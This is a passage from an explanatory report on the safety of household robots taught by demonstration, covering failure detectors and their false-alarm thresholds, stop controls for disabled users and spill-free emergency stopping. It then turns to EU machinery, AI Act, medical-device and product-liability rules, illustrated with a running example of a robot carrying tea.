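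*Conformal prediction* is a way to set the threshold. Suppose the manufacturer has 19 successful rollouts, notes the highest score in each, and uses the largest of these 19 numbers as the threshold. If the next successful rollout is of the same kind, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it comes first and sets off a false alarm is therefore 1 in 20, or 5%. For n rollouts and a false-alarm limit α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

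k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. *SAFE* (2025) uses a more refined version in which the threshold changes over the course of the task.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that produced random scores would meet the 5% limit but miss 95% of failures. The guarantee also requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the new rollout must be statistically interchangeable with the earlier ones. A task that Ana has just invented breaks this assumption if the manufacturer set the threshold using other tasks.

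Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports that successful rollouts scored about the same on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, so its thresholds carried over well. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, found much worse results for existing detectors, which stayed within their false-alarm limit on unfamiliar tasks in at most 21% of the runs that had passed calibration. The team's own detector, VLA-TuG, did so in 40% to 86%. Ana's household could avoid part of the problem by setting the threshold from its own successful cold-water trips, as long as later trips resemble them.

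Detection is useful but far from complete. On simulated tasks it had not trained on, the better of SAFE's two versions gave a failed rollout a higher failure score than a successful one about 78% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Seligmann and colleagues used a measure that combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of failures caught), where 1 is perfect. On a real task with cups, their detector scored 0.93 with one robot policy and 0.63 with another.

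An alarm must also come early enough for someone to step in. Podolinsky and colleagues marked the moment in each failed rollout when someone would have needed to intervene, and counted only alarms raised by then. They found that detectors should be trained on what happens before a failure, because training on the aftermath produces detectors that recognise failures that have already happened. Training on the earlier period improved early detection on unfamiliar tasks by up to 30% over the best learned alternative. Their method also sets limits on missed failures and false alarms together, and both limits held in every certified run on familiar tasks.

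An alarm at the moment of failure counts as early by this measure, though it would be too late for a robot that needs a second to stop while carrying a full mug. Other papers, such as *FailureSpot* (2026), give detection times as a fraction of the rollout. On a 40-second trip, detecting a failure earlier by 5% of the rollout gains two seconds. Some delay comes from the detector's design. Seligmann and colleagues smooth their measure of disagreement between plans so heavily that a sudden change has only 10% of its full effect at the first update and about 65% after ten.

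These detectors are also better suited to catching clumsy movements than to catching a goal the robot has wrongly inferred from its demonstrations. If the robot smoothly brings Luis the wrong white box, they may not raise an alarm, because its plans are consistent with one another and the kitchen looks familiar.

### Asking for help

When an alarm goes off, the robot can ask someone what to do. How often the question is necessary depends on how rare failures are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and gives a false alarm on 5% of successful trips. If the robot fails on 5% of trips, 1,000 trips produce 40 correct alarms and about 48 false ones. If it fails on only 1%, they produce 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so about six out of seven questions are unnecessary. A stricter alarm threshold leads to fewer questions but more missed failures. *SAFECAST* (2026) describes this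 trade-off for this whole family of detectors.

The false-alarm rate doesn't measure the effort of answering each question. If the robot performs each of ten taught tasks four times a day, a 5% rate means two needless interruptions daily. For someone with fatigue, getting up twice to inspect a mug may take more effort than making the tea. After dozens of false alarms, Ana may start saying yes from her armchair without checking, much as hospital staff learn to ignore monitors that beep too often.

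Asking Luis raises a different problem, because he may forget the question, become upset when the robot repeats it, or agree to whatever it suggests. Suppose a delivery has a 95% chance of being safe, and Luis says yes 90% of the time when it is safe and 70% of the time when it isn't. His yes raises the chance that it is safe only to about 96%, so the robot would have bothered him and learned almost nothing.

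The robot should therefore look again from another angle before asking for help. If it still needs help, it should put the mug down so that no harm results if nobody replies. It should then ask a person who can judge the situation, offering a concrete choice such as "this table or the windowsill?" If the same question keeps coming up, Ana or Mara should teach the task again rather than keep answering.

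### Stop controls

People also need a way to stop the robot when it fails to detect a problem. A stop button on the robot's body is little use to someone who can't reach it, and a spoken command may fail for someone with slurred speech. Most alternatives also have weaknesses that matter in an emergency.

| Control | Who it could suit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large button on a chair or bed | Someone who can move one hand or foot reliably | Out of reach after a fall |
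| Head switch, or a tube operated by breath | Someone with little limb movement | The robot may displace it while feeding or dressing them |
| Any loud sound | Someone who can't form words clearly | A television may trigger it, and it is hard to use with a full mouth |
| Pushing the arm away | Someone who may not remember a button | Works only once the arm is within reach |
| Switch that the person must keep pressing | Someone alert with a steady grip | Tiring, and a spasm may hold it down |

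Two controls that fail in different ways are safer than one. A second switch that didn't depend on the screen would have helped Henry Evans when the robot's arm hid his controls.

Speed matters as much as the choice of control. If someone needs three seconds to operate a switch, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels 1.5 metres before it receives the signal. At 0.1 m/s, the limit for the arm in Evans's home, it travels 30 centimetres. The robot should move more slowly for people who take longer to stop it. It should also treat a lost connection to the switch as a request to stop.

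### When stopping is unsafe

Factory robots usually respond to danger by stopping as fast as they can. If a robot is carrying hot tea, a sudden stop may avoid a collision but spill the tea and burn someone. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, ran the water test that Tsai and colleagues cite, and later revised its figures. In a cylinder 8 centimetres wide, about the size of a mug, the water's surface tilted 26.4 degrees when the arm stopped in 0.72 seconds, and 5.0 degrees when a controller that predicted the sloshing stopped it in 0.99 seconds.

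In a mug of that width, a tilt of 26.4 degrees raises the tea by about 2 centimetres at the edge, and a tilt of 5 degrees raises it by 3.5 millimetres. If Ana leaves a centimetre free below the rim, only the gentler stop keeps the tea in. However, the arm was moving at about 0.5 m/s, so with steady braking it would travel roughly 7 centimetres further during the gentler stop. At another point in the movement, the gentler stop was just as quick.

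The method assumes that the liquid is still when the stop begins, that the container has a simple shape and that the arm can move in any direction. It also treats all directions as equally dangerous, although spilling tea towards Luis is much worse than spilling it towards the wall.

Standing still afterwards may not be safe either. If the robot freezes while holding a hot mug above Luis's lap, he might grab or knock the mug. A better response is to slow down smoothly, move the mug away from him, put it on a stable surface and then wait for instructions.

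Dressing is harder because the right response depends on what the person is doing. If the robot freezes when Ana has one arm in a sleeve, the spring-like controller from the earlier example pulls on her with 50 N if she shifts 10 centimetres, and she may be stuck with her arm raised until someone comes. Making the spring ten times softer would lower the pull to 5 N and let her move. But if she is leaning on the robot, the sudden loss of support could make her fall. The robot needs to detect whether she is supporting herself before it relaxes its arm or lets go of the garment.

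### The argument for open-world safety

Tsai and colleagues argue that a household robot can cause harm even when every safeguard works as designed. They want the robot to keep meeting its safety requirements in situations nobody anticipated, which they call *open-world safety*. They base their argument on three ways that protection can be lost.

The robot may misread the context. In the main example from Tsai and colleagues, someone asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table. The robot recognises both objects and plans a path that touches nothing but the lamp. The cord then drags the pitcher off the table. A collision filter would approve every movement, because the arm never gets near the pitcher. Tsai and colleagues also point to a real four-legged robot with a similar weakness. In 30 trials, its remaining failures came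 from misunderstanding the scene or putting a boundary in the wrong place, not from crossing a correct boundary.

The robot may also forget relevant history. Suppose someone interrupts it while it is rinsing a dark cloth it used to wipe up paint. Later, another person asks it to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and the task record may even list it as cleaned. Tsai and colleagues argue that the restriction on using the cloth should remain until the robot has evidence that this particular cloth is clean. In Ana's home, the same mistake could involve a knife that has touched raw chicken.

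Finally, the robot may recognise a danger too late to respond safely. A robot carrying a full cup, for example, must start braking early to stop without spilling, so a safety filter that intervenes at the last moment may be unable to prevent a collision without causing a spill.

These problems can combine. For example, the robot might detect the cord, postpone moving the lamp, do another job, and then resume based on an approval that is out of date. Adding more safeguards may not help if they all rely on the same old information about the room.

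Tsai and colleagues propose that a robot store its safety requirements separately from its current task, with a record of who may change them. A guest could ask it to fetch something, but not to enter a room the owner has put off limits. The robot would look for missing evidence, such as where a cord runs, and treat anything it couldn't establish as unknown rather than safe. A fast, simple controller would handle urgent reactions while slower models interpreted the scene.

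More capable robots may avoid some of these problems without a separate safety system, since understanding cords makes a robot both safer and better at moving lamps. Tsai and colleagues reply that ability no longer ensures safety when a robot reaches the limit of what it can do, because it still has to do something with the tea it can't deliver. Their argument is convincing, but it comes from a position paper with no experiments. They also assume that faulty software can't bypass the safety mechanism and that the robot has enough information and time to act. The second assumption is often doubtful in a home.

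### Safeguards that don't understand the task

The opposing argument is that a safeguard can limit an injury even when the robot misinterprets the situation. A light, padded arm hits Luis less hard whether or not the robot has recognized him as a person. A lid on the tea limits spills even if every model in the robot is wrong about its surroundings.

Force limits can prevent some harms but not others. Dragging a 2-kilogram pitcher across a wooden table takes roughly 8 N, which is less than the arm needs to lift a 1-kilogram lamp. Any force limit that lets the robot lift the lamp would therefore also let it drag the pitcher off the table.

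| Harm | Protection that needs no understanding | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Impact and clamping | Light, padded arm with speed and force limits | Injuries to people frailer than the limits allow for |
| Pulling during dressing | Force limit, or a clip that releases the garment | Falls by someone leaning on the robot |
| Scalds | Lidded cup and lukewarm tea | Kettles, pans and soup |
| Wrong medicine | Locked cabinet | Anything left on the counter |
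| Hob left on | Automatic shut-off | Fires that start before it acts |
| Choking | Little beyond not letting the robot feed people | Most of the risk, if it does |

Simple limits are the best first defence against the robot hitting, squeezing or pulling someone, because they work even when the learned policy performs badly. The risk of spills, mix-ups and choking depends on what the robot is carrying, who it is for and what has just happened. To prevent these harms, a household has to rely on less proven software, keep a person nearby or not give the robot the task.

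## What do standards and product rules require?

Product safety rules generally make the manufacturer responsible for a machine's safety before anyone buys it. The manufacturer works out how people will use the machine, looks for dangers, reduces them and keeps a written record. This process suits a machine whose job is known in advance. The maker of Ana's robot knows its motors, sensors and speed limits, but doesn't know that Ana will teach it to carry hot tea to a man with dementia.

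### How a manufacturer assesses risk

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets out the procedure in detail. The manufacturer has to:

1. define the machine's limits, including its intended use and any "reasonably foreseeable misuse"
2. identify the hazards and the situations in which they arise
3. estimate each risk from the severity of the possible injury and its probability
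4. decide whether the risk needs reducing
5. remove the hazard or reduce the risk

The manufacturer must first design out hazards where it can, then add protection against those that remain, and rely on warnings only for the risk that is still left. After that, it compiles technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

A dishwasher only washes dishes, so its manufacturer can list the hazards, such as scalding water, upright knives and a toddler at the open door. A teachable robot can learn so many tasks that its hazards don't fit in a short list. In a home with 200 portable objects and 30 surfaces, there are 6,000 tasks of the form "put this there", even before considering whether the object is hot, sharp or full.

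The manufacturer can't leave these tasks out of its assessment. Foreseeable misuse includes any use outside the instructions that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", and people will predictably ask a household robot to bring them a hot drink. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) in the European Union's Machinery Regulation, manufacturers should also allow for consumers knowing less about machines than professionals do. A line in the manual forbidding hot drinks would therefore be a weak defence if the robot could have detected a hot mug and refused to lift it.

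Factories handle the same problem by giving part of the work to an integrator. A robot arm has no particular task when it leaves its maker, so the integrator fits the gripper, programs the job and assesses the risks of the complete installation. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), the current International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for industrial robot applications, covers this stage from integration to decommissioning. Ana does an integrator's job at home when she teaches a general-purpose arm to carry tea, but nobody expects her to write a risk assessment.

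### The standard for service robots

The closest international standard for a robot like Ana's is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers "personal care robots", including mobile servant robots and machines that people wear or ride. ISO circulated a draft of the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, in 2024. The new edition drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025. In mid-2026, ISO still listed it at that stage, and the 2014 edition remained in force.

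The 2024 draft covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots in personal and professional service. It excludes toys, medical devices, industrial robots, and cleaning robots that have their own standards. A robot with several intended uses is covered if any one of them is within the scope, so adding a vacuum attachment to a covered robot doesn't exempt it.

None of the draft's clause titles mentions learning, teaching or demonstrations. The closest is "Autonomous decisions and actions", which has subclauses on safe design, safeguards, user information and testing. The draft also lists four operating modes: autonomous, manual, semi-autonomous and maintenance. Guiding the arm by hand would presumably count as manual mode, but that mode governs what the robot does while Ana is holding it, and the danger to Luis comes later.

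The introduction to ISO's draft states that risk depends on how someone has "installed, programmed, operated, and maintained" the robot, but the draft places its requirements on the manufacturer and the supplier. That is reasonable, since a technical standard can't impose duties on lay users, but the manufacturer then has to control the risks of programming that it never sees.

The draft defines "allowed contact" as any contact with the robot that the manufacturer permits. If the manufacturer permits a light bump against an arm and Mara then teaches the robot to wipe Luis's mouth, the robot will deliberately make contact that the manufacturer may never have considered. The draft gives some attention to people like Luis. Under a footnote, designers should consider whether the data in certain other standards, such as how fast people approach a machine, suit the intended users, "especially for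 elderly people and children".

Other standards, some still in development, partly overlap with ISO 13482. ISO's working draft *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 25874) collects requirements common to industrial and service robots, and states that service robots may have users of "any age or ability". ISO 25785-1, also in development, covers robots that must actively balance, but only industrial ones. Cutting power to the motors can also make a home humanoid such as NEO fall over. In North America, UL 3300 covers consumer, service and educational robots.

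Standards are usually voluntary, but they can have legal weight. If the European Union publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. To support this *presumption of conformity*, the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex linking its clauses to the Machinery Regulation. A committee of CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, is responsible for the European version, which the German standards body DIN plans to publish as DIN EN ISO 13482, according to DIN's project page, *Robotics*.

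### Is a home robot "machinery"?

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Ergonomics, Human Factors and Machinery*, a page by FEES, the federation of European ergonomics societies. Neither the regulation nor the directive necessarily covers every home robot.

The European Union's new Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. A Wi-Fi connection is enough to make a product radio equipment, and the recitals give a connected washing machine as an example. The Regulation doesn't define "household appliance", but the European Commission's guide to the 2006 directive described such appliances as equipment for housekeeping functions like washing, cleaning and cooking.

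A robot sold only to fold laundry could plausibly fit that description, but one sold to dress people doesn't. A robot sold to learn whatever its owner shows it is hard to classify. The annex in ISO's draft suggests that the drafters expect service robots to count as machinery.

If a robot is an appliance instead, its maker doesn't have to meet the more specific requirements for machines that learn. The radio equipment rules still apply, as does the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which requires manufacturers to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where relevant.

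### What the Machinery Regulation requires of robots that learn

The European Union's Regulation describes machines whose behaviour changes through learning as having "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee, at the time of sale, from the intended evolution of that behaviour. If the manufacturer advertises teaching by demonstration, learning new tasks is clearly part of the intended evolution, even if the manufacturer has no particular task in mind.

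Several of the technical requirements bear directly on the tea task:

| Requirement | Consequence for the tea task |
|---|---|
| A learning machine must not act "beyond its defined task and movement space" | The maker must decide what the robot's "defined task" is |
| Nobody may change settings or rules during learning if this could create a hazard | Ana's demonstrations must not be able to raise a speed limit |
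| An object held by the machine must not fall or fly out | The gripper must keep hold of the mug if the power fails |
| An emergency stop must not create additional risks | A hard stop that throws tea over Luis is a problem |
| Designers should avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration | The maker shouldn't rely on Mara watching 59 trips closely |
| Where relevant, the machine should communicate what it plans to do and why | A preview would help, if Ana can understand it |

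How much protection the first requirement offers depends on what "defined task" means. If the manufacturer defines the task as "carrying closed containers of up to one kilogram between horizontal surfaces", an open mug of tea falls outside it, and the robot must not carry one. If the definition is "any task the user demonstrates", it covers everything Ana teaches, and the requirement would restrict only where the robot moves.

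The requirement about settings can also be read in two ways. It first appears after a sentence about the limits of safety functions, which suggests that it protects limits such as speed caps. A manufacturer could then comply by locking those limits and letting users teach freely within them. But the Regulation later repeats the requirement without mentioning safety functions. Read literally, the repeated version covers any rule created during learning that could lead to a hazard, including a policy for carrying hot tea.

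The narrower reading makes more sense for a product designed to learn, because almost any useful household task can go wrong. Under the Regulation, if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the machine must still come as close to it as possible. A manufacturer that relied on this exception would still have to explain why it hadn't taken easy precautions, such as making the robot refuse to carry an open hot drink.

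### When an outside body must check the robot

Most manufacturers can assess their own machines. The European Parliament's official summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories that need third-party assessment. One is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform safety functions. The list also includes machines with such systems built in, though the third-party assessment then covers only those systems.

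A *safety function* carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. The robot's policy for carrying a mug of tea isn't normally a safety function, because its purpose is to deliver the mug, but a learned filter that prevents spills is one. The policy may therefore need no outside check, even though it is the part most likely to spill the tea, while the filter does need one.

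The rule makes sense because people rely on a safety function when everything else fails, so an unreliable one is especially dangerous. It also encourages manufacturers to use simple speed and force limits, which don't need machine learning. But it discourages them from adding a learned filter where simple limits can't help, as with spills. If a manufacturer relies on the policy itself to keep the arm away from people, the policy arguably performs a safety function.

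The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" either. A spill filter could learn from 150 recordings in a laboratory and never change again after sale, so it wouldn't evolve in Ana's home. It would need third-party assessment if the term covers any behaviour produced by machine learning, but not if it covers only behaviour that keeps changing in use. The second reading could save a manufacturer a good deal of time and money.

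### Is teaching a substantial modification?

A *substantial modification* is a change after sale large enough to require a new safety assessment. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change is substantial only if it passes all these tests:

- It is one that "is not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer".
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
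- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Ana's demonstrations change the robot digitally, and hot tea adds a risk of burns. But the manufacturer planned for users to teach the robot, so it can argue that the change was foreseen. Others could respond that it foresaw teaching in general, but not this task with this person. The text is unclear about how specifically the manufacturer must have foreseen the change.

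Ana's task probably fails the last test anyway. A lid and lukewarm tea would reduce the risk, but neither involves the robot's safety control system. A new software limit that keeps open cups away from laps might pass the test if it were part of that system. Teaching the robot to lift a heavy casserole from a high shelf could also pass if the robot then needed extra weight in its base to stay upright.

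This makes the legal test a poor guide to danger. A robot taught to bring Luis tablets could kill him by bringing the wrong ones. The remedy is a locked cabinet, not a guard or a heavier base, so the most dangerous task Ana could teach might not count as a substantial modification.

If a taught task did count as a substantial modification, the consequences would depend on who taught it. Anyone who makes such a modification normally takes on the manufacturer's duties, including the risk assessment, the documentation and the declaration of conformity. But the Regulation exempts a non-professional user who modifies "his or her machinery" for "his or her own use".

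| Teacher | Likely position if the task is a substantial modification |
|---|---|
| Ana | Exempt, if "own use" includes helping her husband |
| A relative who teaches remotely | Unclear, because the robot isn't theirs and neither is the use |
| Mara, as part of her paid work | Not exempt, because she is a professional user |
| An employee of the manufacturer | The manufacturer already has these duties, and it probably planned the change |

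The exemption is sensible, because it would be unreasonable to make Ana issue a CE declaration for a tea task. But it removes her duty without giving it to anyone else. The manufacturer assessed the robot before the task existed, and no authority inspects the task. For Mara, the rule is too strict. She may be the most careful teacher in the household, but she has the most to fear from teaching a task that qualifies.

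### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It classifies AI as *high-risk* if the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant product law requires a third-party assessment of that product. High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

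The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how this works for robots. Since 27 July 2026, when it came into force, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
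| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses that it lists itself |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as certain medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | The AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation |

The Omnibus also clarified that AI used only for convenience or user assistance isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Ana's tea policy is a convenience, but its failure could scald Luis, so it seems to count as a safety component. It is high-risk only if the robot also needs a third-party assessment. A robot whose safety functions are all conventional usually doesn't need one, even if its learned policy handles boiling water.

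A connected robot that counts as a household appliance is also unlikely to be high-risk. Radio equipment sometimes needs outside assessment, but the European Union's amendments do not count an assessment required only for risks other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

The AI Act has its own definition of substantial modification, which suits taught tasks better than the one for machinery. It covers changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. A provider could therefore document a range of permitted learning, have the system assessed for the whole range,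 and let it learn within those limits.

The AI Act's article on predetermined changes would be a useful model for home robots, but it may never apply to most of them. The Omnibus lists the parts of the Act that the Commission must reflect in the Machinery Regulation, including quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The article on predetermined changes isn't on the list. Unless the Commission goes further, a robot classed as machinery will still be subject to the older test based on guards and stability.

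### When an assistive robot is a medical device

The same robot can be a household product or a medical device, depending on what the manufacturer sells it for. Under EU law, medical purposes include the "alleviation of, or compensation for, an injury or disability". A robot marketed for fetching drinks isn't a medical device merely because its user has a tremor, but it could become one if the manufacturer advertised it as helping people with tremor to drink safely.

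Under EU medical device law, someone who changes a device's intended purpose, or modifies it in a way that may affect compliance, can take on the manufacturer's obligations. The law makes an exception for a person who adapts a device already on the market for an individual patient without changing its intended purpose. If the maker sold the robot to help disabled people drink, teaching it where a user keeps his cup looks like such an adaptation, but teaching it to dress him looks like a new purpose.

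Not all medical devices need an outside check. Powered wheelchairs, for example, are in the lowest EU risk class, and their manufacturers assess them themselves. A simple assistive arm could be in the same class, in which case its AI wouldn't be high-risk under the AI Act.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also looks at intended use. It classifies eating, dressing and grooming aids with a medical purpose as daily activity assist devices, which are low-risk and generally need no clearance before sale. However, a device can lose that exemption if it uses fundamentally different technology from existing ones. A robot that has learned to bring a fork to someone's mouth works very differently from a thick-handled spoon, so its manufacturer might well need clearance.

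A manufacturer that needs clearance can ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. FDA guidance for AI devices allows for automatic changes and for changes that differ between patients or sites, both of which a robot taught at home would need.

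Such a plan could plausibly cover a feeding robot that learns a new plate position, a slower pace or a preferred side of the mouth. The manufacturer can list these changes, set a safe range for each and have the robot test itself against fixed criteria. The plan could not cover "any task the carer demonstrates", because nobody can write acceptance criteria for an unknown task. The device must also stay within its intended use. For each listed change, the plan would need a test that works in a home, and few households would run 59 trials per change.

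### The United States, China and Japan

An ordinary home robot faces fewer requirements before sale in the United States than in the EU. The Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve products in advance and relies heavily on voluntary standards such as UL 3300. A company must report a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the Commission can seek a recall.

This approach depends on someone recognising a defect. If Ana's robot spills tea, the cause could be her three demonstrations, the learning software or a full mug, so one spill shows little. If robots in 500 homes learned to carry drinks over people's laps when no user had demonstrated that, the learning software would look defective, but only a manufacturer that collected reports of such incidents would notice the pattern.

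China and Japan have both adopted the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 as a national standard. As in Europe, the starting point for taught tasks is therefore a safety assessment that the manufacturer carries out before anyone has taught the robot anything.

### What a standard for taught behaviour would have to specify

A standard can't list every task, but it can sort tasks by what happens when they go wrong. The table is one possible scheme.

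| Worst likely result | Example | Before the robot may do the task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience | Folding towels | A preview that the owner approves |
| Minor injury | Carrying a lidded cup of lukewarm tea | A preview and a set number of supervised trips |
| Serious injury | Carrying an open hot drink or a knife | Supervised trips, plus a limit that the manufacturer has tested |
| Death or permanent injury | Feeding, or bringing medicine | Allowed only if the manufacturer designed and tested the robot for it |

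The robot would have to determine the category at least partly by itself, because Ana might label a task "bring cup" when the cup holds boiling water. A temperature sensor could detect the heat, but no sensor can detect from the outside of a white box whether it contains mints or heart tablets. The standard would therefore have to specify what the robot does when it can't determine the category. The safe choice is to assume the more dangerous category and ask the user.

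The standard would also have to specify which settings no demonstration can change. These should include speed and force limits, the stop controls, and the areas or people that the robot must avoid. The robot should match the speed of a demonstration only when it can do so safely, because a speed that is safe for Ana's hand may not be safe for a heavier robot arm.

Manufacturers would also need to test the teaching process. Expert demonstrators would make the robot look better than it is, so the test should use lay people of different ages, including some with tremor, weak grip or poor eyesight. Testers should include bad demonstrations, such as three identical trips or one with a spill, and change the room before the robot runs the learned policy. The manufacturer would have to count harmful outcomes separately from failed deliveries. The robot would pass only if it did the task safely or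 refused to learn it.

Approval of a task should lapse when the conditions it was based on change. To enforce this, the standard could require the robot to record which version of the policy passed which check. The European Union's Machinery Regulation already requires a five-year log of interventions and safety software versions, but that log is only for proving conformity to authorities. Ana needs a simpler record showing that last night's update cancelled approval of the tea task until someone tests it again.

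Someone must also have authority to approve a task. The owner is the obvious choice, but Ana may be too confident in her own teaching, and Luis bears much of the risk. For tasks that could cause serious injury, the standard could require a second adult to watch the trials. It should let a paid carer such as Mara do this without legally becoming the robot's manufacturer, though that would also require a change in the law.

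Strict rules can disadvantage the people who need such robots most. Someone who can't lift a spoon may gain far more from a feeding robot than a healthy person gains from one that folds towels, and might reasonably accept more risk. If the standard bans residents from teaching feeding altogether, that person has to wait for a manufacturer to decide that the market is large enough to develop that skill. One compromise would be to let residents change the pace, the angle and the order of foods within limits the manufacturer has tested, but not retrain the policy that controls movement near the mouth.

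## Who is liable when a taught robot injures someone?

Suppose the robot is carrying Luis's tea through the kitchen doorway when Mara, the visiting carer, walks into its path with an armful of laundry. The robot doesn't slow down, and the tea spills and scalds her forearm. Her treatment and lost wages come to €20,000.

The same accident could follow from good or bad teaching. Ana may have paused at the doorway in all three demonstrations to check that nobody was coming, and the robot never learned what the pause was for. Or she may have been in a hurry, filled the mug to the rim and walked through without looking, and the robot copied her. Mara's burn is the same in both cases, and she probably can't tell which one happened.

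### Which European law applies?

The main European law is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even if they weren't careless. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud. An injured person could claim financial losses, and compensation for pain if their country's law allows it.

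The Directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. If the manufacturer supplied Ana's robot on or before that date, the 1985 directive still applies. That law also imposes liability without fault, but it has no provisions specific to software or learning. The new Directive originally said "after 9 December", which would have left a robot first supplied on 9 December covered by neither law. A correction in May 2026 changed the date.

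An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were behind in passing them. About four months before the deadline of 9 December 2026, the law firm Reed Smith's tracker, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress.

Germany has since updated its product liability law. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (press release, 2026, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The German rules cover apps and AI from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). As of 4 December, the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

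This delay could matter to Mara because a person generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. If her country has no new law in place, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as the wording allows, but she may not get all of the Directive's benefits.

### Was the robot defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, and how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

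*Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the version with explanatory recitals, goes further. One recital states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This fits the case in which Ana carefully demonstrated a safe trip and the robot turned it into a dangerous one. But recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles, which still require a defect. A robot can hurt someone without being defective, just as a sharp kitchen knife can.

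If Ana taught carelessly, the manufacturer has a better argument, because the robot did what she showed it and developed no unexpected behavior. Mara would answer that a robot sold to untrained people should be able to cope with a hurried demonstration. It could refuse to carry an open mug filled to the rim, or slow down at doorways whatever the demonstrations contain. Under European Union legislation, manufacturers must expect foreseeable lapses of concentration and can't substitute a warning for a safe design.

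The manufacturer might also argue that the tea policy didn't exist when it sold the robot. Under the old law, showing that a defect arose after sale was usually a good defence. The new Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and a product normally stays within that control as long as the manufacturer can send it updates. The Directive's recitals mention machine-learning algorithms.

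It is somewhat unclear what counts as software. Weights changed by fine-tuning are easy to treat as part of the robot's software, but a video used as a prompt only adds a recording, and the recitals exclude mere information, such as the content of media files, from the definition of a product. However, the robot is a product either way, and Mara can argue that the defect lies in how its software handles a demonstration. It would be odd if her compensation depended on how the robot learns.

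A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge at the time. It would struggle to use this defence for a taught robot, because researchers have repeatedly shown that robots learn the wrong thing from correct demonstrations. Countries can restrict or exclude the defence. Finland is keeping its exclusion, according to Reed Smith, while Germany allows the defence for most products.

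### Does teaching make Ana the manufacturer?

Anyone who *substantially modifies* a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, takes on the manufacturer's liability. The Directive borrows the test of what is substantial from product safety law, which for machinery means the test based on guards and stability. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

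- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Teaching the robot as the manufacturer intended will rarely meet the first condition, at least if the risk assessment covered the kind of task Ana taught. Such teaching is also within the manufacturer's control, because control includes modifications by others that the manufacturer authorises, and a company that advertises "show it once and it learns" has authorised Ana to teach the robot.

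If the manual forbids hot drinks and Ana teaches the tea task anyway, the manufacturer can deny that it authorised this change. Ana doesn't become a manufacturer, because the rule applies only to someone who supplies the modified product or puts it into service *in the course of a commercial activity*. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer also covers people who develop a product for their own use, which might include someone who makes a policy at home. They have a complete defence if they never put the product on the market or into commercial service.

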